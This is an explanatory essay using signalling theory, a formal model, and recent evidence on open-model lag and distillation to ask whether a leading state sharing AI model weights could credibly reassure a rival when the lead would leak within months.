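# Whether sharing AI capabilities that will soon leak anyway is too cheap to reassure a rival

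## What is the objection to sharing what will soon leak?

Reassurance, in international relations, is a state's attempt to convince a rival that it does not intend to threaten the rival's vital interests. Governments have tried it with speeches and arms inspections, and some writers on artificial intelligence now suggest that the state leading in AI could share some of its capabilities with the state that trails. One objection is that AI capabilities spread quickly. If the rival would soon have had the capability anyway, the leader gives up little by sharing it, and a leader with hostile plans could share it just as easily.

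A leading state, the sharer, might offer its newest AI model to a trailing state, the rival, as proof that it doesn't want to dominate anyone. If experts in both capitals expect the rival to have an equivalent model within four months whether or not it accepts, those four months are the sharer's exclusive months, the time it would have had sole use of the capability if it hadn't shared.

The gift is a file containing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so an engineer who left the developer's building with the weights on a drive would have stolen a working system.

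Theft is only one of the ways in which the rival might get there by itself. A company in the rival state could send millions of questions to the sharer's model and train its own model on the answers, so that the new model acquires part of the old one's ability. This is distillation. A third company might publish the weights of a comparable model for anyone to download, which is an open release. Or the rival's researchers might simply catch up. In what follows a leak is any of these, that is, any loss of exclusivity that the leader did not choose as a gift to the rival. (Independent catch-up is not a leak in ordinary speech, but it does the same thing to the lead.)

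### Why a leader would want to reassure a rival

The United States' motive for reassuring rivals is mostly self-interest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from the claim that powerful AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is technically possible. But foreign governments may still fear it, and a government that expects a rival to threaten its survival may prefer to attack while it still can.

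That would be a preventive attack. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, applies the term broadly to force or related means, such as cyberattacks, that a state uses to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict. The possible targets he lists include data centres, chip foundries, the models themselves and the people who build them.

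A frightened rival could also respond by racing harder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that advanced AI is faster and easier to develop if its makers disregard safety, so a state desperate not to come second has a reason to skip precautions. If it then lost control of its system, the leader would suffer too. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers and militaries find it easier to be careful when they know their competitors are being careful.

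Analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, breaks the alarmed view into three steps: China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, it will therefore sabotage the American effort, and Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) rate the overall probability of war as low, but think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. If that is right, the trailing side has some reason to fear an attack by the leader. According to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Brookings testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Chinese policymakers want a technology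 that speeds up many ordinary sectors and are not aiming at human-level general AI.

A leader doesn't need to settle this dispute before trying to reassure a rival, because war between nuclear powers would be so terrible that even a small chance of it justifies some effort. The reassurance doesn't have to be complete, either. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that domination is possible, that the leader is on course to achieve it, or that the leader would want it. Such a rival may need only a little more confidence to conclude that attacking is not worth the risk.

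### What a state can prove about its intentions

The theory behind the objection usually divides states into two kinds. A benign state wants security and would not use an AI lead to dominate others. It might use the new model only to improve its hospitals and harden its own networks. A hegemony-seeking state would use the lead to dominate if it could, for instance by disabling the rival's military communications and then dictating terms over a disputed territory. Real governments don't fit these types neatly, and they change. Patell and Guest warn that even a signal that correctly reveals a state's current intentions may not reassure a rival about the next leader, or about the same leader once overwhelming power is within reach. The simplification is still useful because the rival's basic difficulty is that it cannot tell which kind of state it faces, since both build data centres and say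 they mean no harm.

A state's claim that it does not seek domination is cheap talk, meaning that the state loses nothing by making it. If the sharer's president privately gives the rival's ambassador this assurance, the ambassador learns little, because a president who did seek hegemony would say the same. The ambassador wants a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by copying it. A state sends such a signal if it scraps the long-range missiles it would need for a surprise attack and cannot quickly replace them. A state planning that attack would lose much more by scrapping them than a state with no such plan.

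An expensive gesture reassures a rival only if a benign state would be more willing to make it than a hegemony-seeking one. Suppose the sharer spent a billion dollars on a monument to friendship. A hegemony-seeking state could afford the monument as easily as a benign one, so the rival should not read much into it. Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

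CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals differently, as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it later backs down. That definition fits promises and threats well, but it fits a handover less well, because once the rival has copied the weights the sharer has nothing left to back down from. Any loss to the sharer, which may be small, comes at the handover itself.

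Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, come close to proposing the handover described above. They observe that a model is computer code, so sharing it with China would be "effectively free" because the giver keeps its own copy. They reject a bare commitment to share because either side could secretly build a better model and pass on an inferior one. Instead, they propose that the two countries jointly run the best laboratory in the world. They write that making peace on AI only requires giving up "a shot at ruling the world."

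Giving up a chance at world domination is a very good signal of benign intent, because a benign state would hardly miss it, while a state seeking hegemony would lose what it wanted most. If the leader had a real chance at lasting domination, the rival should learn a great deal from seeing it hand over the model. But in the case with four exclusive months, the domination would not have lasted.

### The argument in five steps

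The objection can now be put in full. It is a reconstruction from signalling theory and does not come from any one author.

1. An act reveals good intentions only if a state with bad intentions would not copy it.
2. What would deter a hegemony-seeking state from copying a handover is the loss of its lead.
3. The lead will be lost soon anyway, through a leak.
4. So the handover costs little, whichever kind of state makes it.
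5. So the handover reveals nothing about which kind of state made it.

A hegemony-seeking government may also gain from making the offer. It gives up four months of sole access to the model, and in exchange its rival may relax, postpone its own crash programme and drop any plan for sabotage. If the government cannot achieve much in four months, this is a good trade, and it will make the offer as warmly as a benign government would. The rival's analysts can work this out too, so if they put the chance that the sharer is benign at 30 per cent before the offer, they should still put it at 30 per cent afterwards. They have no reason to lower it either, because the objection does not treat the offer as a trick. A benign sharer may be sincere and still be unable to show it by sharing a model that will soon leak.

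Patell and Guest reach a related conclusion by a different argument. They argue that sunk costs, which a state incurs upfront regardless of what it does later, cannot separate restrained states from aggressive ones when the prize is a decisive strategic advantage. Both kinds want to avoid a preventive war, but the aggressive kind has more to gain from avoiding it because it can go on to dominate. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained kind would accept. Their argument depends on the size of the prize, whereas the leak objection is that the sharer gives up too little. A handover escapes their argument only if the sharer would otherwise have kept its lead long enough to use it. The sharer would then be giving up the lead itself and not just money, and without the lead there may be no prize. But according to step 3, the lead would not have lasted that long.

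The whole argument depends on step 3, which is an empirical claim. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived. Others expect a small lead to grow as AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. How fast leads have eroded so far is a question of fact, and the four months in the example is only an assumption. Even a correct estimate would not show how much a state could do with that time.

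Several replies are available, and they do not all attack the same part of the argument.

The reply from timing disputes step 4 on the grounds that the months before the leak may be the valuable ones. If so, a state that shares its model the day it is finished gives up something substantial, even if the rival would have caught up within months, while a state that waits until the week before the expected leak gives up almost nothing. On this view, how much the state gives up depends on when it shares, and "soon" is too vague to support the argument.

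The reply from completeness is also an objection to step 4. Completeness is how much the recipient gets of what it needs to run, adapt and improve a capability. A distilled model may have only part of the original's ability, and a thief with the weights may lack the training methods and the engineers who know why earlier attempts failed. If the sharer provides all of that, it gives the rival more than any leak would have, and the argument leaves out this extra sacrifice.

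Bargaining leverage is a problem for step 2. A leader could sell access to its model, or withhold it until the rival made concessions. If it gives the model away, it loses those concessions as well as its lead, so the loss of the lead is not the only thing that might deter a hegemony-seeking state from copying the gesture. But this reply succeeds only if the lost concessions matter more to a hegemony-seeking state than to a benign one. If both would accept the loss, sharing the model is like building the monument, and the rival can't use it to tell them apart.

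The remaining reply is that step 5 is true but doesn't settle the matter. A rival that has the model is less exposed to the sharer, whatever the sharer intends. Goldstein and Salib argue similarly that if both powers obtained transformative AI at the same time, the existing balance of power would survive and the risk of conflict would fall. This could hold even if neither government learned anything about the other's motives. But the rival must be able to use what it receives, so Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

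### Whether sharing reveals intentions and whether it is wise

Whether the handover would prove anything does not settle whether the sharer should make it.

Even an informative gift can be a mistake. Mueller notes that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI because authoritarian governments could use it for repression and to alter the balance of power. Someone who accepts that argument should oppose handing over a frontier model even if doing so would fully reassure Beijing. Sharing may also be politically impossible. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* says this plan would give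 China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks these concessions are the ones most likely to defeat the agreement in Washington.

An uninformative gift can be a good idea, and safety research may be an example. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share methods for keeping advanced AI under human control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They say that such sharing would signal cooperative intentions, but also that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. If the second claim is right, a hegemony-seeking state has the same reason to share the research as a benign one, so by step 1 the sharing reveals rather little, though it could still prevent a disaster.

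RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that better "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese developers drive faster and more dangerously, and recalls that American policymakers had a similar worry about giving permissive action links to Pakistan. This is a separate dispute about what the recipient would do with what is shared, and the concern would apply equally if everyone already knew Washington's intentions.

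## Why would a cheap handover reveal nothing?

The first step of the objection is that an act reveals good intentions only if a state with bad ones would not copy it. This idea comes from the economics of hiring. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant claims to be excellent. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an employer could learn more from a diploma than from those claims, even if nothing taught at college made anyone better at the job.

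His example has two groups of workers, one producing goods worth 1 and the other goods worth 2. Education costs the less productive group 1 per unit, counting effort as well as money, and costs the more productive group half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement leaves a less productive worker with $2 - y^*$, which is worse than the basic wage of 1 if $y^*$ is above 1. It leaves a more productive worker with $2 - y^*/2$, which is better than the basic wage if $y^*$ is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups completely. If the employer requires less than 1, both groups study and collect the high wage, which the employer eventually notices. If it requires more than 2, nobody studies.

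Education separates the two groups of workers because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, Spence noted, employers might still demand a diploma and everyone might still get one, but employers would learn nothing from it. Even a difference in cost is not always enough. If education were available only in amounts of one unit or three, three would be too expensive for the good workers and one would not keep the others out, so employers could not use a diploma to tell them apart.

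An AI handover is closer to the lumpy case than to the main example. A student can usually choose how long to study, but a state can't easily choose how long its lead would have lasted, because that depends on thieves, competitors and its own security.

### From workers to states

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) credits James Fearon with adapting Spence's idea to relations between states. Fearon was mainly concerned with threats and how a government could show that it would really fight. The same logic applies to reassurance, where a government has to show that it is peaceful. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, two theorists who think that peaceful states can often recognise each other, looked for acts that would hurt an expansionist state more than a peaceful one. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) lists their suggestions, which include cutting one's forces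 unilaterally, passing up easy chances to expand, signing arms control agreements, and buying defensive weapons even where offensive ones would be more efficient.

Kydd turned this into a formal model, which he applied to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains the model clearly. Two states interact twice, and each time each state either cooperates or defects. If a state cooperates and the other defects, it is hurt equally whether it is benign or hostile. But only a hostile state gains from defecting against a partner who cooperates, so when it cooperates, it gives up that gain as well as risking the same harm as a benign state.

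The result depends on how much is at stake in the first meeting. If little is at stake, a hostile state may cooperate at first so that it can cheat later, when there is more to win. If a great deal is at stake, even a benign state may be too frightened to cooperate. In a range between these extremes, benign states cooperate and hostile ones don't, so cooperating proves good intentions. Kydd argued that such a range exists however little the two states trust each other, though very suspicious states have to start with something smaller.

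Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that real situations often fall in the right range. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played it for small sums of money. The experimenters secretly assigned each player benign or hostile incentives, and told players only the odds that their partner was benign: one in three, one in two or two in three. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 per cent. Since about half of all players were benign to begin with, partners could learn very little from a cooperative move when the first round was worth less than the second, but quite a lot when it was worth more.

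But when initial trust was low, pairs of benign players ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes, which is more often than Kydd's theory predicts. The players were undergraduates playing for a dollar or two, so these percentages don't carry over to a government deciding whether to give away its best AI model. The direction of the effect is still what Spence's and Kydd's theories suggest.

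Kydd's optimism relies on states being able to start with stakes of the right size. Two governments that distrust each other can begin with a minor trade agreement and negotiate over missiles later. A government that wants to reassure its rival by sharing a particular AI model has less control over the stakes, because the gift's value depends largely on how fast capabilities leak. There may well be a range of stakes at which a gesture is informative, as Kydd says, but the handover may fall outside it.

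### What an honest state gives up

A signal can hurt a dishonest sender without hurting an honest one. This is often true in coercive bargaining, which Yoder compares with reassurance. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to show that it cares enough about something to fight for it. For example, a president who publicly vows to defend an island will look weak if she later backs down. The vow is therefore dangerous if she is bluffing, but if she means it, she loses nothing by making it as loudly as she likes.

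Yoder finds that few reassurance signals have this property. A state that cuts its army is less able to attack its rival, but also less able to defend itself against the rival or anyone else. Benign states care about their own defense, so they may send only small, safe signals, which hostile states can copy without giving up much.

A signal gets weaker as it gets easier to send, and defensive weapons are a good example. If they cost more than offensive weapons of the same military value, buying them is evidence about a state's plans, but a benign state has to spend more to provide it. If they are cheaper, a benign state pays nothing extra, but many hostile states would buy them too, and only the most aggressive would insist on offensive weapons.

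Even a state with no wish to rule the world might want to keep a new AI model to itself for a few months. It could use the model to find and repair holes in its own power grid before anyone else had a tool for finding them, or to strengthen its position against some third country. Exclusive access is therefore valuable to a benign state, though less valuable than to a state that would also use it to coerce its rival.

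### A model of the handover

Let $L$ be the number of months of exclusive access. Each month is worth $v_B$ to a benign state and a larger amount, $v_H$, to a hegemony-seeking one. A state that hands the capability over on the first day therefore gives up $v_B L$ if it is benign and $v_H L$ if it seeks hegemony. In return, it gets a calmer rival, which is worth $R$.

$R$ exists only because the rival could otherwise do harm. Yoder makes this a general condition of reassurance, since a state has no reason to reassure a rival whose distrust can't harm it.

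Suppose that a state shares whenever the calm is worth at least as much as the months it gives up. A benign state then shares if $L \le R/v_B$, and a hegemony-seeking state shares if $L \le R/v_H$. Since $v_H$ is larger, the hegemony-seeking state stops sharing at a shorter lead. Only the benign state shares when

$$\frac{R}{v_H} < L \le \frac{R}{v_B}.$$

This is the informative range. It has the same form as Spence's condition that the education requirement must lie between 1 and 2, but it is measured in months of lead rather than units of education.

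Suppose, for illustration, that $v_B = 1$, $v_H = 4$ and $R = 12$, in arbitrary units. The informative range then runs from just over 3 months to exactly 12.

| Exclusive months ($L$) | Cost to a benign state | Cost to a hegemony-seeking state | Value of calm | Who shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 96 | 12 | Neither |
| 6 | 6 | 24 | 12 | Only the benign state |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | Both |

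Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the sharer is benign. Bayes' rule gives the probability it should hold after a handover:

$$P(\text{benign} \mid \text{shares}) = \frac{0.5 \times P(\text{shares} \mid \text{benign})}{0.5 \times P(\text{shares} \mid \text{benign}) + 0.5 \times P(\text{shares} \mid \text{hegemony-seeking})}$$

If the lead would have lasted 6 months, a benign state certainly shares and a hegemony-seeking one certainly doesn't. A handover therefore raises the rival's probability that the state is benign from 50 per cent to $0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1$, or 100 per cent. This is separation, in which the two kinds of state act differently. If the lead would have lasted 2 months, both kinds certainly share, so the probability after a handover is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$. The rival has received valuable software but is as unsure as before. This is pooling, in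 which both kinds act alike. If the lead would have lasted 24 months, neither kind shares, so there is no handover to interpret.

In the two-month case, the hegemony-seeking state gives up four times as much as the benign state would, but it still shares because the 8 it loses is less than the 12 it gains from calm. A handover can therefore be "too cheap" in the objection's sense even if it is expensive in the ordinary sense. The lost months could be worth many billions of dollars, and the handover would still reveal nothing if the hegemony-seeking state valued the calm more.

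A high price doesn't help by itself either. Both kinds of state would build the monument to friendship if it cost 10, because the calm they gain is worth 12, and neither would build it if it cost 15.

However, a cost that is equal for both kinds of state can help tell them apart when it is added to an unequal one. Suppose that either kind, with a two-month lead, could hand over its model only by also bearing an extra cost of 6. The benign state would accept its total cost of 8, but the hegemony-seeking state would refuse its total of 14. (Any extra cost above 4 and up to 10 would have the same effect.) The extra cost separates them only because the lost months already cost the hegemony-seeking state more. For the handover to separate them, the value of calm must fall between the two totals, which is possible only if the totals differ.

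### Why a little leakage helps

Some leakage can make sharing more reassuring, even though it reduces what the sharer gives up. In the example, a state whose security could protect a 24-month lead would not share even if it was benign, because 12 units of calm are not worth 24 units of lost advantage. If leaks cut the expected lead to 6 months, the same benign state would gain by sharing, and the rival would have good reason to believe it was benign. If leaks cut the lead to 2 months, the state would give up even less by sharing, and doing so would no longer prove that it was benign.

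Some leakage therefore makes an honest government willing to share its capabilities, but if there is too much, a rival can't tell whether the government is honest. A government that improved its laboratories' security enough to extend its lead from 2 months to 6 would make its offers to share more believable. If it then extended the lead to 24 months, it would probably stop making those offers.

The benign state's fears lower the upper limit of the informative range. If a dangerous third country made exclusive months twice as valuable to the benign state, so that $v_B$ rose to 2 while $v_H$ stayed at 4, the range would end at 6 months instead of 12. If $v_B$ rose to 4, the range would disappear, because both kinds of state would give up equal value by sharing. These numbers illustrate Yoder's point about honest senders. If a benign state valued its exclusive months at nothing, it would share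 a lead of any length, and the range would have no upper limit.

If greater fear of the rival made both kinds of state value calm at 60 instead of 12, only leads of 15 to 60 months could provide reassurance. A lead of 6 months or even a year would be too short, just when reassurance would be most valuable. Spence noticed a similar problem with education. If it is too rewarding compared with what it takes to get, everybody gets it and employers may no longer learn anything from it.

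### More than two kinds of state

The jump to 100 per cent depends on the assumption that all hegemony-seeking states value their lead equally, which is surely false. Some might have a plan for using this particular model against the rival, while others might be waiting for a better one. Yoder prefers to place states on a continuum, from those whose goals fit well with a rival's to those whose goals don't fit at all. He also reports that, across models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently take what they want now and accept the opposition rather than pretend that their goals are compatible.

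Suppose the rival thinks that half of hegemony-seeking states are patient and value each exclusive month at 1.5, while the other half are in a hurry and value it at 12. With a 6-month lead, the patient states would lose 9 by sharing and the hurried ones would lose 72, so only the patient ones share. With a 2-month lead the losses are 3 and 24, and the outcome is the same. The benign state shares in both cases, so a handover raises the rival's confidence that the state is benign from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. Sharing the longer lead no longer proves that the state is benign, but sharing even the shorter one is now some evidence of it, because a hurried hegemony-seeker would have refused.

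This is some comfort to the sharer, but perhaps not much, because the patient aggressor is the kind a rival should worry about after receiving a gift.

A handover is also hard to interpret because states have goals on many issues. Yoder argues that in reassurance it is often hard to tell which goal explains a given act. His example is China's claims in the South China Sea, which might reflect national identity, natural resources, military power or control of shipping, each of which affects American interests very differently. Similarly, a state that gives away an AI model may have no interest in dominating its rival, or it may intend to dominate it with something other than AI.

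### When calm is worth more to an aggressor

So far, both kinds of state in the model benefit equally from calm. But Patell and Guest point out that an aggressor has more to gain from avoiding an attack, and it can use the calm to prepare. It might share this year's AI model, watch its rival relax, and keep next year's much stronger one for itself.

Yoder describes this incentive in states whose power is growing. If such a state shows hostile aims early, stronger states may stop its rise, so it has an incentive to cooperate until it is strong enough not to need to. In the early 2000s, China mostly cooperated with US-led institutions, but some American observers noted that a China with hostile aims would have done the same to avoid containment while its economy grew. Its cooperation was therefore weak evidence of what it would do later. An AI leader that expects its advantage to keep growing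 is in a similar position, even though it is already ahead.

Let calm be worth $R_B$ to a benign state and $R_H$ to a hegemony-seeking one. The informative range becomes

$$\frac{R_H}{v_H} < L \le \frac{R_B}{v_B}.$$

If $R_B$ stays at 12 and $R_H$ rises to 30, the hegemony-seeking state now shares any lead of up to 7.5 months, so the informative range shrinks to leads of more than 7.5 and up to 12 months. A handover with 6 months left, which was perfect proof before, now proves nothing, because the hegemony-seeking state would give up 24 to get 30.

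The extra payment that made the two-month handover work also fails here. It would have to be more than 22 to deter the hegemony-seeking state, but the benign state would give up if it were above 10.

At $R_H = 48$ the informative range vanishes, because both kinds of state share leads of up to 12 months and neither shares a longer one. In general, an informative range exists only if $R_H/R_B$ is smaller than $v_H/v_B$. The aggressor may value calm more than a benign state does, but by a smaller factor than it values its lead more. With these numbers, it must value calm less than four times as much as a benign state does.

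Beyond that point the signal reverses. If $R_H$ were 60, a hegemony-seeking state would share leads of up to 15 months, while a benign one would still stop at 12. Sharing a 14-month lead would then prove bad intentions, because only a state with great plans for the resulting calm would give up that much for it. Such a large difference may be unrealistic, but the example shows why a rival can't judge a handover by its generosity alone.

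The rival has some influence over how much a handover reveals. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) models a declining state that adopts limited containment, short of war, towards a rising one. Containment reduces the rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of benign intentions. With AI, a trailing state might similarly accept the shared model but keep hardening its networks and building its own data centres. An aggressor that hoped to find its rival unprepared would then gain less from sharing the model.

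But the caution has to hurt the aggressor more than a benign sharer. If it lowered $R_H$ from 48 to 30 and $R_B$ only from 12 to 10, sharing would become informative for leads longer than 7.5 months and up to 10 months. If it halved both, to 24 and 6, each kind of state would share at leads of up to 6 months and the rival would still learn nothing. Hardened networks probably pass this test, because they mainly hinder a state that plans to attack them. A crash programme by the rival to build its own dangerous system might not, because it would also frighten a benign sharer.

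Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, identify another situation in which hostile states have little reason to pretend. A state that doesn't know what the receiver would regard as cooperative can't be sure which act to imitate. It may as well pursue what it really wants, and its behaviour then reveals its intentions. They illustrate this with the split between China and the Soviet Union. A handover of frontier AI doesn't fit this situation very well. A rival might suspect a hidden flaw in the model, but most aggressors would guess that giving away something the rival badly wants looks friendlier than keeping it.

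### Calm depends on what the rival concludes

Treating $R$ as a fixed reward for sharing is still a simplification, because the rival relaxes in response to what it comes to believe. If it works out that both kinds of state would have made the same offer, it has no new reason to relax about the other state's intentions, and an aggressor may not get the calm it wanted from sharing.

Suppose again that calm is worth the same to both kinds of state, but that its value rises in proportion to the rival's confidence that the sharer is benign. Calm is then worth 12 if the rival is certain the sharer is benign, 6 if the rival stays at 50 per cent, and nothing if the rival concludes that the sharer is hegemony-seeking. With a 2-month lead, a hegemony-seeking state still loses 8 by sharing. If such states were known always to share, the rival would stay at 50 per cent, calm would be worth only 6, and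 sharing would leave the state 2 worse off. If they were known never to share, the rival would trust any state that did, calm would be worth 12, and a hegemony-seeking state that shared would be 4 better off.

Neither pattern can last, and the stable outcome is that the hegemony-seeking state shares half the time. Two out of every three sharers are then benign, so after a handover the rival is 67 per cent confident that the state is benign. At that level of confidence, the hegemony-seeking state gains 8 from the rival's calm, exactly what it loses by sharing. Kydd's model produces the same kind of partial imitation when trust and the first-round stakes are both low. In this version, imitation is complete only when the lead is 1.5 months or shorter. When the lead is between 1.5 and 3 months, a handover is weak evidence of good intentions, and it becomes stronger evidence as the lead gets longer.

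So the objection goes too far, for some short leads, when it concludes that the handover reveals nothing. The rival's scepticism reduces what an aggressor can gain by pretending, so the handover still reveals a little. How much it reveals depends on how closely the rival's calm is tied to what it believes about the sharer. If the rival would relax simply because it had the model, whatever it thought of the sharer, then $R$ is closer to a fixed reward and the two-month handover is uninformative again.

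A rival can also be too sceptical. If it has decided that any handover is a trick, no state can calm it by sharing, so no state shares, and the rival never sees anything that might change its mind. This could happen even with a 6-month lead, in the middle of the informative range. Spence found the same problem in the job market, where an employer's beliefs about highly educated applicants can persist because no such applicants ever apply. A handover in the informative range can therefore prove something only if the rival is willing to be persuaded.

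An employer hires many people and sees how they perform, so if its beliefs about diplomas are wrong, it will usually find out after a few years. A state may only ever receive one such handover, and it may not learn what the sharer intended until it is too late to matter. It has to estimate from outside what the sharer loses and gains. It can only guess how much a month of sole access is worth to a government that may be hiding its aims, or what that government would do with a period of calm. The length of AI leads is easier to study, because rivals have already caught up with several generations of models.

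## How fast do AI leads leak, and how sure can the sharer be?

Most recent public estimates put the best open AI models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights and sell access. That range is too wide to show how much sharing would reveal about the sharer. In the worked example above, lengthening the lead by four months, from two to six, turned sharing from no evidence about the sharer into conclusive evidence. The estimates also cover only models that companies chose to release, and nobody has published comparable figures for theft.

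### Open release and independent catch-up

These two routes are hard to separate, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. When a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai publishes a new model, other countries gain it through open release, and everyone learns that China has caught up with some earlier American model. Developers have their models before they publish them, so release dates make China look slightly slower than it is.

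Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

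"Not significantly better" is a generous test for open models. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap grows from four months to six. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

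Unreleased models can add months to a lead, because a state can use a model as soon as engineers finish it, before its public release. If a developer keeps a model in-house for two months, and an open equivalent appears four months after the public release, the state has had six exclusive months.

The choice of tests can matter even more. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI estimates each model's ability from its answers to test problems, then checks when American models reached the same level. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that it considered uncontaminated, and committed to the set in advance.

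On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6, a model from the American developer Anthropic, scored 91. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 60. One would expect this pattern if developers had tuned their models to the public tests, but it doesn't prove that they did.

A rival that fears an attack may care most about cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. It also tested the models on simulated computer networks. On one of these, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert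 about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The seven-month figure comes from a small set of simulated networks with no active defenders, so AISI treats it as weaker evidence than the four-month one. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It declines to predict the next gap because two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and open models may take longer to match those.

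Later figures are a little higher. An October 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts open models six to seven months behind on cyber, and a September study found a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. These numbers don't form a clear trend. AISI's cyber gap narrowed while Epoch's general gap grew slightly, and the two groups use different tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave a range of four to eight months based on other organisations' data, which a careful sharer could reasonably use.

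A government could easily misjudge how fast its AI lead will leak, as the reception of Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot released the model in July 2026, and according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it immediately beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted only 37 days between the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 and K3's. An official who looked only at the ranking might have concluded that the American lead was down to about a month.

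A week after the launch, British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of K3's cyber skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a test of 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of compromise, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. K3 may have been nearly level with them at designing web pages but still far behind in the skills that matter to a military.

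But K3 completed the whole network exercise in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. So the American models were no longer the only ones that could do it, though they were much more reliable. A leader loses exclusivity gradually, and faster for some uses than for others, but counting exclusive months treats it as all or nothing.

### Distillation

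As soon as a company sells access to a model, a competitor can start training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The competitor can't easily start earlier, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. A government that kept a powerful model inside its own agencies would therefore have much less to fear from distillation than a company with millions of customers.

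Chinese developers' use of American models' answers as training data is well documented. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Chinese researchers had American models answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, and companies then built software to automate the process. Beijing encourages this practice, known as distillation, as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers elsewhere do it too.

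We can't tell from these records how much any flagship Chinese model owes to distillation, and the public has mostly accusations to go on. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns that he said let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable 5, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Moonshot gave no comment in Reuters' account of the dispute, carried by The Standard, but it had told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

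On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory alleging that distillation had been "the core, not merely a supplement" of AI development at six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) since at least late 2024. The agencies were much more cautious about Beijing's role, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out. They wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" and did not accuse the government of directing them.

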